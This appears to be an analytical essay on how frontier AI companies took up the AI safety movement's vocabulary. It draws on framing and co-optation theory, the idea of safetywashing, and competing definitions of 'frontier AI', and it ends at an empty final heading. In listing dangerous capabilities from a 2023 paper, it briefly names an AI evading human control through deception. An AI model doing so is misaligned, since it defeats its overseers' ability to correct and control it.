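# How AI companies took up the vocabulary of AI safety, and whether its meaning survived

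## The AI safety movement, the companies, and the words they share

The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers, funders, organisations and campaigners who have argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could cause large-scale disaster, up to human extinction. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Since about 2023, these companies have described their work largely in the movement's terms: "frontier AI", "responsible scaling", "catastrophic risk", "safety", and "alignment", which means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

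Many of the AI industry's critics worked in the industry or funded part of it, and people from both sides wrote some of the terms together, so the industry did not simply borrow its critics' language.

### Where the movement came from

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, as a threat to humanity's existence. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and for some years there were few others like it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, has only nine entries for 2005 to 2013, and they involve almost no money. For 2024 to 2026, companies account for 26% of the recorded activity, nearly as much as researchers at 29%. The compiler warns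 that the counts partly reflect a more thorough search of recent years, so the shares are rough, but industry has clearly moved from the edge of the field to near its center.

Much of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique, describes an insular community that grew mostly outside universities and whose members share methods, funders and a preoccupation with long-term catastrophe. The paper also follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the movement's ideas to the eugenics tradition. The description of a small, interlinked world doesn't depend on that genealogy, and the record of who founded and financed the labs supports it.

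### The same people on both sides

In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer that human extinction would probably occur, that technology would likely play a part, and that AI was the greatest risk. According to the Center for Journalism Ethics, in *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, DeepMind made its 2014 sale to Google conditional on Google setting up an ethics board to oversee the technology. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. The website Future Timeline (2015) wrote in its coverage of the launch that many of OpenAI's employees and board members had already spoken openly about existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects).

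Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee safety and governance work. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts the foundation's spending on technical AI safety that year at $43.2 million, and this grant made up most of it. The foundation expected close involvement with a leading lab to increase the amount of safety research, and it thought such labs essential for raising "the general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk". So the funder wanted, in part, a lab that talked seriously about AI risk. The foundation also disclosed on the grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

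In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the company among that year's new AI safety organisations, a sign of how blurred the line between the movement and the companies had become. It is also hard to say when in Karnofsky's career the movement's words became the company's. He went from Open Philanthropy to a visiting post at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where he wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic to work on that policy.

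People also join companies they disagree with. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, left in late 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he considered several arguments against such moves: a salary and shares can bias a person's judgement, a company can restrict what its staff publish, one lab can employ too much of the field's talent, and a respected recruit can make people trust the company more than they should. He went anyway, judging Anthropic probably good for the world on balance, though he said he was less sure of this than he would like. He also had the impression that he worried considerably more about misaligned AI than the typical person there. The movement and the companies can therefore share staff without sharing views, and a company document may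 put a matter less strongly than any of its authors would have.

AI companies and the safety movement developed some of the vocabulary together. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) introduced its subject as "what we term 'frontier AI' models". Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as people from two institutes within the movement, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They noted that authorship did not imply endorsement by their employers. When the term later appeared in company announcements, some of the authors were already company employees.

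### Frames, and how speakers fit them to an audience

Sociologists who study protest have tools for this kind of problem. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, took the notion of a frame from Erving Goffman, for whom it was a scheme of interpretation that lets people recognise and label what happens around them. In a movement's hands a frame is a way of presenting an issue so that an audience sees what the problem is, who or what causes it, and what to do about it. Diagnostic framing covers the problem and its cause: "companies are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control". Prognostic framing covers the remedy: "test every new model for dangerous abilities, and stop if it has them". (Benford and Snow add motivational framing, the call to join in.)

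Agreeing on a diagnosis narrows the range of remedies that seem reasonable, but people can still disagree about which to pursue. Benford and Snow cite the American campaign against the death penalty, which divided into abolitionists, who wanted to end it, and litigators, who tried to save individual clients. The AI safety movement has a similar division. Carlsmith distinguishes "capability restraint", slowing or halting the development of the most advanced AI, from "safety progress", learning how to make such systems safe. He wants both, but others in the movement put restraint first, and some of them conclude that people should not work at a lab at all.

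This is why it matters which part of a frame a company adopts. OpenAI's 2018 Charter matched the movement's diagnosis almost exactly when it expressed concern that the last stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Its remedy was for OpenAI to be at the cutting edge itself, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter also said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A campaigner who wanted no race could accept the diagnosis, reject the remedy and watch closely whether OpenAI kept its commitment to stop competing.

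Frame alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems, means linking a movement's frame to the outlook of the people it wants to persuade. David Snow and colleagues introduced the idea in 1986 and distinguished four ways of doing it. In Benford and Snow's terms, a movement can connect its frame to a compatible one that exists elsewhere (bridging), emphasize values its audience already holds (amplification), widen its concerns to include the audience's own (extension), or try to change what the audience believes (transformation).

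*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, bridged the AI safety movement and mainstream machine learning, whose researchers then had little patience for talk of superintelligence. The paper focused on "accidents", which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when engineers give a system the wrong objective or make some other mistake in building or training it. It treated "AI safety" as the public's name for reducing that risk, and described the subject in terms of standard methods such as supervised classification and reinforcement learning. Researchers could now work on AI safety without holding any view about extinction. This widened the field, and it also put into circulation a meaning of "safety" that left out extinction, years before the companies had much to sell.

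Benford and Snow wrote about movements, and applying their terms to companies stretches them somewhat. But a company also tailors its message to the people it needs, including customers, regulators and recruits who worry about AI. Benford and Snow also observed that an audience trusts a frame less when it sees the speaker act against it, and more when the speaker has standing, and both points apply to companies too. Peace groups in the 1980s, for example, liked to put former members of the defence establishment on the platform. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic lent similar standing to a statement on AI risk when they signed it in May 2023. Its sponsor was the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that drew over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, according to VentureBeat. The same article reported that the Center's director had become an adviser to Musk's new lab, xAI.

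### Where companies speak

How far a word commits a company depends a good deal on where the company uses it. OpenAI's Charter is a statement of purpose, but an unusually specific one. It includes a promise to stop competing, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. But a company can leave such a promise out of later statements. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company. He kept the terms "catastrophic harm" and "alignment" and expected periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts, but did not repeat the promise to stop competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, when OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda built on the newer principles.

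Web pages can also change after publication. In Future Timeline's December 2015 quotation from OpenAI's launch announcement, the company wants AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". In the current version of the post (OpenAI, 2015), the sentence ends at "as possible". This example rests on one contemporary quotation, but it is a reason for caution when dating a company's vocabulary from its live website.

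Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's annual tax filings and found no mention of safety in the one released in November 2025. Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained the word "safely", but the texts she reproduces contain "safe AI" from the start and "safely" only from 2022. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argues that it will make it harder to hold the company's boards accountable for safety. OpenAI responds that it changed its words and approach to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity.

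Joint pledges, such as those several companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, are public promises that no law enforces. A single company sets out in a safety framework which dangerous capabilities would oblige it to add safeguards or pause. The company can rewrite the framework, and *Whose Safety?* objects that companies design such frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Model reports, often called "system cards", accompany a new model and give the results of its safety tests. Advertising is aimed at customers, to whom "safe" may mean only that a product will not embarrass them, and consumer protection law limits how far it can mislead.

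Officials hear directly from the company in testimony, and a knowingly false statement can be a crime. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told a US House subcommittee on OpenAI's behalf that he would concentrate on ethics, workforce issues, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. Safety was not one of his three headings, although "Long-term safety" is one of the four headings in the Charter that OpenAI published the same month.

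The choice of word also has legal consequences once legislators copy it. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what the experts who coined "frontier AI" meant.

### A timeline of the terms

The dates below belong to prominent documents and events. Staff had often used a word in research papers before it reached one of these.

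| Date | Document or event | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to an ethics board | "ethics" |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announces its launch | "safely", since gone from the page |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | "AI safety", in the sense of preventing accidents |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | "long-term safety", "value-aligned" |
| May 2023 | Heads of three labs sign the statement on AI risk | "extinction" |
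| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues publish; four companies launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | "frontier AI" |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces its Superalignment team | "alignment" |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | "responsible scaling", "catastrophic risk" |
| May 2024 | Companies sign pledges in Seoul | "frontier AI safety" |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 appears | "safely" leaves the mission statement |
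| April 2026 | Altman sets out OpenAI's five principles | "catastrophic harm" and "alignment" stay |

Governments have dropped words too. *A genealogy of AI safety* records that in 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A company document may use a word from the AI safety movement because a founder believed in the idea before the company existed, because a new recruit brought the word from a foundation, or because someone in the policy department noticed that regulators liked it. The text is the same in each case, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the movement persuaded the company.

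## What co-optation means and how to recognise it

Whether a movement has won a company over depends on what the movement asked for and what it got. The sociologist William Gamson turned this idea into a method in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which studied 53 "challenging groups", many of them trade unions, active in the United States between 1800 and 1945.

Gamson measured success in two ways. A group had won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests", in the wording that Giugni (1994) quotes in *The outcomes of social movements*. It had won new advantages if the people it campaigned for gained something during the challenge or in its aftermath. A group can have either without the other, so there are four possible outcomes:

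| | Supporters gain new advantages | Supporters gain nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

Suppose some campaigners want a frontier lab to stop training a model. If the lab invites them in and stops, that is a full response. If it stops but still dismisses them as cranks, it has preempted them. If it ignores them and carries on, the challenge has collapsed. If it puts one campaigner on an advisory panel, thanks the others in its safety report, and finishes training on the day it had planned, it has co-opted them, even if nobody lied or stole a slogan.

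The evidence for the typology is weaker than its neatness suggests. Giugni notes that Gamson barely used the four outcomes in his analysis and mostly tested the two measures separately. Sociologists also disagree about why groups succeed. Gamson found that groups did better with a single demand, a centralised organisation and no factions, and that disruptive groups did better than polite ones. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980, found that organisation and tactics had no effect, and argued that national crises mattered instead. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, calls this the strongest threat to Gamson's findings. If Goldstone is right, people can easily credit a movement with a change that events caused. Frontier labs took up the language of catastrophic risk in 2023, soon after ChatGPT became a sensation, and some of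 them might have done so even if nobody had campaigned for it.

Even in cases that look simple, it is hard to show that protest changed a company's decision. In 1995 Shell announced that it would dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, many drivers (especially in Germany) bought their petrol elsewhere, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, points out that a third party, such as a politician, could still have changed Shell's mind.

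Greenpeace had one clear demand, but the AI safety movement has several, and they conflict. When a lab announces that it is hiring fifty safety researchers, someone who wanted more safety research may think the lab has done what they asked, while someone who wanted the lab to stop may see co-optation. So anyone who alleges co-optation has to say which demand the company refused.

Any judgement about whether a movement has been co-opted needs a date, because an advantage the movement holds now may be gone in a few years. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that authorities make concessions to calm a protest and withdraw them once it dies down. A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

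### Taking in people and taking in words

Philip Selznick used the idea of co-optation before Gamson did, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a book about the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and promoted farming across a poor region of the American South. For Selznick, an organisation co-opts outsiders when it brings them into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence. The Authority did this with the region's established farming interests. It gained their support but also gave them a say, and its farm programme came to favour the better-off farmers they represented.

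In Selznick's account, the organisation therefore had to give something up through co-optation, which later uses of the word often leave out. Selznick also distinguished between giving outsiders real power, because they are strong enough to demand it, and giving them only a public share of the responsibility. Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which came with Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017, could fit either description, depending on what a director in that seat could actually stop.

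Co-optation, to combine Gamson's and Selznick's ideas, happens when an established actor takes in a challenger's people, language or standing without granting what the challenger sought. "Standing" means the credibility a challenger has because people think it is independent. Holdo and Bengtsson explain in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that contenders who work with an elite and gain nothing from it no longer seem credible or independent, so they lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. On this account, co-optation leaves a movement worse off than a plain refusal would have, because after a refusal it could at least have kept complaining.

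Co-optation can also be slow. Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, studied community mediation, a movement that arose in the United States in the late 1970s. Its founders thought the courts were expensive, slow and unresponsive to local needs, and wanted volunteers to help people settle disputes in their own communities. Many also cared about social justice and local control of mediation. Over the next 25 years, the movement became more institutionalised and worked more closely with the courts it had set out to avoid. Coy and Hedeen divide this change into four stages, each with several steps, and taking over the movement's language is one of the steps.

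Coy and Hedeen write of degrees of co-optation, so "partly" is a legitimate answer to whether AI companies have co-opted the movement. If language is only one step among many in their model, a company's use of the movement's words is evidence of that step only. Evidence of the other steps would have to come from what happened to the movement's people and goals.

### Queer arguments in Vermont

*How the Right Usurped the Queer Agenda* (Burke and Bernstein, 2014) defines a narrower kind of co-optation, frame co-optation, in which opponents adopt some of the content of a movement's language while subverting its intent. The paper studies the politics of gay rights in Vermont, which in 2000 created civil unions, a legal status that gave same-sex couples the state benefits of marriage without the name.

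"Queer" here refers to a radical strand of the movement. Mainstream gay rights groups wanted same-sex couples to have what married couples had. Queer critics tended to ask why the state should favour married couples at all, when people live in all sorts of households. An opponent of gay rights could use the same argument. A queer radical and a religious conservative might both say that the state should not hand out benefits on the basis of who sleeps with whom, but the radical means that more kinds of household should receive the benefits, while the conservative means that gay couples should go without.

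Once conservatives have repeated a queer argument often enough, anyone who makes it in a newspaper seems to be supplying the other side with material, and has to spend much of the article explaining how the two positions differ. Burke and Bernstein found that conservative opponents in Vermont took up queer discourse, and that queer positions became less tenable as a result. Queer arguments then receded from both the mainstream and the alternative gay and lesbian press.

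Burke and Bernstein considered and rejected two other explanations: that mainstream gay rights activists had silenced the radicals, and that a strategy of going to court had excluded any argument a judge wouldn't accept. Anyone making a similar claim about AI has to rule out similar alternatives. If talk of human extinction faded from public debate, the companies' use of safety language might be the cause, but the movement's moderates might also have found such talk embarrassing, or its lobbyists might have noticed that legislators preferred to hear about cyberattacks. Vermont is also a single case, so it shows that frame co-optation can happen but gives little idea of how often it does.

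The case is persuasive because it shows both that opponents took up the arguments and that the people who had been making those arguments could no longer use them. Much commentary on AI companies shows only the first.

Lewin (2021), in *Nothing is as it seems*, builds on this work with the concept of "discourse capture", the use of progressive language for right-wing ends, and distinguishes four forms. Opponents of feminism resignify a word by giving it a new meaning, as when they turn "gender" from a category of analysis into the name of an ideology. They shift an argument by keeping the conclusion and changing the grounds, as Irish campaigners against abortion did in the 2018 referendum when they asked voters to "love both" mother and unborn child. They mimic names and symbols, as the French campaign against same-sex marriage did when it called itself La Manif pour Tous ("the protest for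 everyone") after a bill known as Le Mariage pour Tous. And they twist a claim by turning it against the people who first made it, as a protester at an anti-gay rally in Kuala Lumpur did with a sign demanding respect for Muslims' human rights.

Lewin writes as a feminist who wants to defeat these tactics, and she defines co-optation as something only the right does. The four forms are useful without that restriction. A lab does something like shifting when it agrees that advanced AI is dangerous and concludes that careful people should therefore build it first. Lewin also argues that a movement can reclaim a co-opted word. Her example is "family". Anti-feminist campaigners had been using it to mean a married man and woman with children, but in a 2019 report UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, deliberately used it for households of every kind.

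### Safetywashing, capture, compromise and drift

The AI safety movement uses the word "safetywashing" for companies that talk about safety but do little about it. Adam Scholl proposed the term in 2022 in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing. Scholl's example of greenwashing was Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California, spends little on its upkeep, and has spent many millions on television advertisements about it. For AI, Scholl cited a start-up that planned to train models to operate every programming interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do harm, but admitted to knowing only what was on the company's website. One commenter remembered the term as common among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

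A few months later, Lizka's *Beware safety-washing* (2023), published on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed ways a company can safety-wash. It can choose whichever approach to safety suits it best, use "safety" to mean that its chatbot isn't rude or biased, or set up a safety team and show it off to journalists but give it no power. Lizka also mentions a related term, "AI ethics washing", for companies that pay lip service to ethical principles.

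Safetywashing is presenting work or a product as a contribution to AI safety when it contributes little or nothing. It wrongs the people it misleads: customers, investors, and recruits who take a job they would otherwise have refused. It depends on the word keeping its meaning, since nobody gains by calling a product safe unless "safe" still sounds good. Co-optation, by contrast, happens to the challenger, here the AI safety movement. A lab could co-opt the movement without safetywashing if it used "safety" in a narrow sense, said so openly, and did excellent work in that sense, while people who meant something wider could no longer make themselves understood.

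But safetywashing can lead to co-optation. The first harm on Lizka's list is confusion, in which "terms lose their meanings" and groups lose focus. One reader alleged co-optation without calling it that. The reader argued that what had happened at Google DeepMind and OpenAI was much worse than safetywashing, because the existence of safety teams there had placated the people who should have been pushing for a moratorium.

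Another reader made the best objection to the whole idea. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the right approach to AI safety is, so "safetywashing" could turn into a "bludgeon" for use on anyone who prefers a different approach. Imagine a researcher who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy and works on preventing the harm that today's systems do. This person is making AI safer and is entitled to say so. Lizka accepted that the danger was real. The objection doesn't make the concept useless, but it does raise the standard of proof: the critic should show that the work achieves little even by the company's own account of what safety is. (Researchers have since tried to test the charge statistically, on the benchmarks that developers use to measure safety.)

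Regulatory capture differs from co-optation in that its target is a public body rather than a movement. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Lewin's "state capture" is broader and covers private firms or individuals manipulating the processes of the state for gain. Either capture or co-optation can happen without the other, but a company could combine them by using borrowed safety language to obtain rules that suit it. Showing this would require evidence about lobbying as well as about words.

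Compromise is harder to separate from co-optation, because in both the challenger ends up with less than it wanted. Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly, whose work on French strikes Giugni reviews, counted compromise separately from success and failure, and found that high unionisation tended to lead to it. So a compromise may be a sign of the challenger's strength. In a compromise over pay, the workers get part of the raise, both sides know which part, and the union can come back for the rest next year. A co-opted challenger gets little beyond recognition and is in a worse position to come back.

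A compromise can also get worse over time. One of Lizka's readers had written a report on the Fair Trade movement, which certifies goods whose producers receive better terms. The reader wrote that the involvement of major companies seemed to have lowered the existing standards and led to more weak rival labels. The reader still thought AI labs had to be involved in decisions about safety, but saw this history as a reason to watch them closely.

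Words often change meaning without anyone co-opting them. In Vermont, civil unions began as a sign of equality and within some years became a sign of inequality. *Framing (In)Equality for Same-Sex Couples* traces much of this change to gay rights advocates, who went to court and showed that civil unions fell short of the equality judges had demanded. The movement changed the term's meaning and benefited from the change. Other words change without anyone intending it, as in "concept creep", the gradual widening of words for harm. A change of meaning is therefore weak evidence of co-optation until one knows who caused it and who benefited.

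### Sincere adopters, co-authors and legislators

The definition of co-optation fits Chevron's butterfly advertisements well enough. It is harder to apply to the frontier labs, because many of their founders believed AI was dangerous before they had a company.

Definitions of co-optation differ on whether someone can co-opt a movement while sincerely agreeing with it. Lewin's account implies that they can't, since it treats intention as one of the marks of discourse capture. Burke and Bernstein's wording leaves more room, because the intent that gets subverted is the movement's, and a person can subvert it without meaning to. There are good reasons to leave motive out of the definition. Outsiders can seldom establish it, and companies have mixed motives anyway. A Forbes article that Lizka describes sorts ethics-washers into those who act from ignorance, those whose good intentions slipped,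 those who spin the truth and those who brazenly lie. Scholl likewise supposed that some of the hotels asking guests to reuse their towels sincerely care about the environment. If a lab's safety report leaves campaigners unable to say what they think is wrong, they lose just as much whether or not the lab's founder believes every word of it.

Defining "co-optation" without reference to motive has a drawback, because the word still sounds like an accusation and a sincere person who hears it will reasonably take offence. It is fairer to use the word for a result and to argue about blame separately.

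The idea of co-optation is harder to apply when a lab helped to coin the term. In Vermont, a movement had its own arguments and an opponent took them. But company staff and movement researchers introduced "frontier AI" together, so the companies can't have taken it from anyone. If a company later means less by such a term than it did at the start, it is more natural to say that it has gone back on its own commitment, which may be bad, than that it has taken someone else's term. The movement could still have lost standing. When its researchers put their names beside those of company staff, they gave the term some of their own credibility, and they can't easily take that back if the company later uses the term for something else. Selznick's notion of co-optation fits this case better than Burke and Bernstein's, since the company has brought in people rather than words. It is also a reason to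 check for influence in the other direction, because farming interests changed the Tennessee Valley Authority and safety researchers may have changed the labs.

A movement's words can also end up in a statute. On Gamson's scheme this looks like success, and it often is, because a law that forces a company to do something it would rather not do is a new advantage, and a more durable one than a pledge. But legislators may also write down what the leading companies already do. Such a law usefully penalises them for stopping, but it also gives them an official definition to cite. A campaigner who says that a model is a catastrophic risk may be told that it falls below the legal threshold for one. Whether the movement has gained depends on whether the law demands more than the companies were already doing, and whether people can still argue in public that the threshold is in the wrong place.

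### Four questions to ask of a word

To apply all this to a particular term, one needs to know four things about it.

1. Who introduced it? If the movement did, a company may have taken it over. If company staff and movement researchers wrote it together, one has to ask instead whose credibility it rested on.
2. What did it first commit a speaker to? The answer should be something a company could visibly fail to do, such as pausing training or publishing a test. Some terms never committed anyone to anything, and in that case there was nothing to dilute.
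3. What does it commit a speaker to now? Here the latest version of a document counts for more than the best-known one, and a law for more than either.
4. Can critics still use it to object? In practice this means looking for people who say "that is not responsible scaling", or "that is not safe", and seeing whether officials and journalists understand them.

The last two answers are most informative when read together. Suppose a term now requires less of a company than it once did. If critics can still embarrass the company by citing the old meaning, the company has broken or watered down a promise, but critics can still use the word. If the old meaning has gone and critics must invent a new term to state their complaint, they are in the position of the queer activists in Vermont. If the term now requires more than it did at first, the movement has gained something, even if a company's lawyers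 drafted the definition.

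## "Frontier AI": a leading model or a dangerous one

People use "frontier AI" to mean either the most capable models at a given time or models capable enough to be dangerous. In 2023 these looked like much the same models, so a speaker could switch between the two meanings without anyone noticing. The meanings cover different models as soon as somebody builds a leading model that is harmless, or a dangerous one that is well behind the leaders.

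### Before 2023

In autumn 2023, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, looked for the origin of the phrase "frontier AI" and reported the results in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on her blog, Making Science Public. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for the phrase, but it did have the adjective "frontier", meaning cutting-edge or pioneering. The older of its two examples is from a 1955 issue of the American magazine *Ordnance*, which called research the lifeblood of "frontier technology". The writer was referring to guided missiles, but stressed how new they were.

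Nerlich searched the news database Nexis and found hundreds of articles about AI as the "next" or "final" frontier. The phrase "frontier AI" itself appeared around 2018, quite often in Chinese news sources. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, the science minister, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, *CIO Magazine* described China as leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The first academic article Nerlich found was written by Chinese authors in 2019 and dealt with AI in medicine. They wanted ethical rules for frontier AI, but by "frontier" they meant only that the technology was new.

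This was a quick search, mostly of English text, and Nerlich says more research is needed. Although it can't show who used the phrase first, it shows that the phrase was in use for about five years before it became a policy term. This bears on an argument just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda, and gave as evidence his claim that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had a few OpenAI co-authors "but predominantly others", and he thought the phrase was older still.

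Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the term's origin, but the author list gives more support to Stilgoe's wider complaint. Although only a handful of the paper's 24 authors worked for OpenAI, two of the six lead authors did, and another worked at Google DeepMind. OpenAI also posted the paper on its website.

### Two definitions in July 2023

On 6 July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as advanced foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They wrote "could" because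 they wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew whether a model had these capabilities. They did not think that any model then in use had them, and by frontier AI they mainly meant the next generation of models.

On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, best practices and sharing knowledge with governments. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested it might be the first true AI lobby. In their founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the companies defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities" of the best existing ones. Only companies that developed and deployed such models could join.

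The Forum's definition doesn't mention danger. A company that calls its model "frontier" in the Forum's sense is claiming to be ahead of its competitors, which it could use in advertising. In the sense used by Anderljung and colleagues, the company would be admitting that the model might help an amateur make nerve gas. Their paper argues that governments should therefore step in, since self-regulation probably won't be enough.

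The definitions also differ on when a model stops being frontier AI. Under the Forum's definition, this happens when a rival overtakes it, even though the old model can still do as much harm as before. Anderljung and colleagues give much less weight to a model's rank. Under their definition, a model might leave the category because society had built better defences against it or had come to understand the risks better.

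Some of the researchers behind the July paper had already used "frontier" in a relative sense, to mean leading models. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) "loosely" defined the frontier as models that come close to or exceed the average abilities of the most capable existing ones, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues did not include danger in this definition but inferred it, because a more capable model can do harm in more ways and researchers understand a new kind of model less well. Seven people were authors of both papers. The four companies' Forum published its definition less than three weeks after the July paper, but that definition is closer to the May one.

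The Forum's announcement does mention minimising risks, and members had to show a strong commitment to safety. But danger was now covered by a separate promise, not by the definition of "frontier", and the members presumably judged whether they had kept it.

### How the British government used the term

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, explaining that the new name reflected the team's focus. It defined frontier AI as models that could severely threaten public safety and global security, almost the same words that Anderljung and two of his co-authors had used in a July blog post. "Foundation model" names a technology that a government might study for many reasons, but with the new name and definition the government gave danger as its reason.

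It did not stick to that meaning. A paper on scenarios for 2030 that the UK government published the same year observed that frontier models could be "disruptive, beneficial, powerful, or risky" without being AGI. The paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the pledges companies signed at Seoul in May 2024, frontier AI meant general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The word "match" fixed a problem with the Forum's wording. On a strict reading of that wording, nobody had qualified for membership, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing models.

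Some people continued to understand "frontier AI" as dangerous AI. Kuszynski (2023), in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, took the term to mean systems with potentially disastrous consequences for humanity, and called the summit's fixation on existential risk a waste of time.

Specialists also mixed the two senses. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the July paper with 23 others, later used the match-or-exceed definition in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* and listed the July definition among "similar" ones. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) combines them, describing frontier models as cutting-edge or highly capable and adding that they "also may possess" hazardous capabilities.

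LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one, and that this benefits those who use them. Their examples include "alignment" and "agent" but not "frontier", though it seems a fair candidate. Nerlich compared "frontier" to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A company can gain from the ambiguity, since the phrase "frontier AI" can make it sound responsible to a minister and impressive to an investor. But Schuett had nothing obvious to gain by treating the definitions as similar. In 2023 the models that worried people were the newest and largest ones, so there was little reason to distinguish the definitions carefully.

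### Why advocates liked the word

People in the AI safety movement openly discussed which words would be well received. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the months before the summit, compares six terms for people trying to improve government policy on AI risk. "Superintelligence" sounded to many people like science fiction, and "transformative AI" was jargon. "Frontier AI" suggested discovery and innovation, and the word "frontier" had a good record in Washington, at least among Democrats. John F. Kennedy had used the slogan "New Frontier", and a recent science bill was called the Endless Frontier Act.

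The post also gives some drawbacks of the term. One person associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism. And because industry had settled on the term, people who used it "might seem more sympathetic to industry than they would otherwise", which the author says could be good or bad depending on the audience. The post notes that the July paper's definition differs from the ordinary one, because a future model could be powerful by 2023 standards, and so dangerous, without being cutting-edge when it appeared.

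This is frame alignment in Benford and Snow's sense, though unusually the movement was borrowing a word that industry had made respectable. An advocate who talked to a senator's aide about "frontier AI" got a hearing that "superintelligence" might not have got, but also sounded a little like a company lobbyist. The advocates knew this when they adopted the term, whether they or the companies gained more from it.

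### Objections to the term

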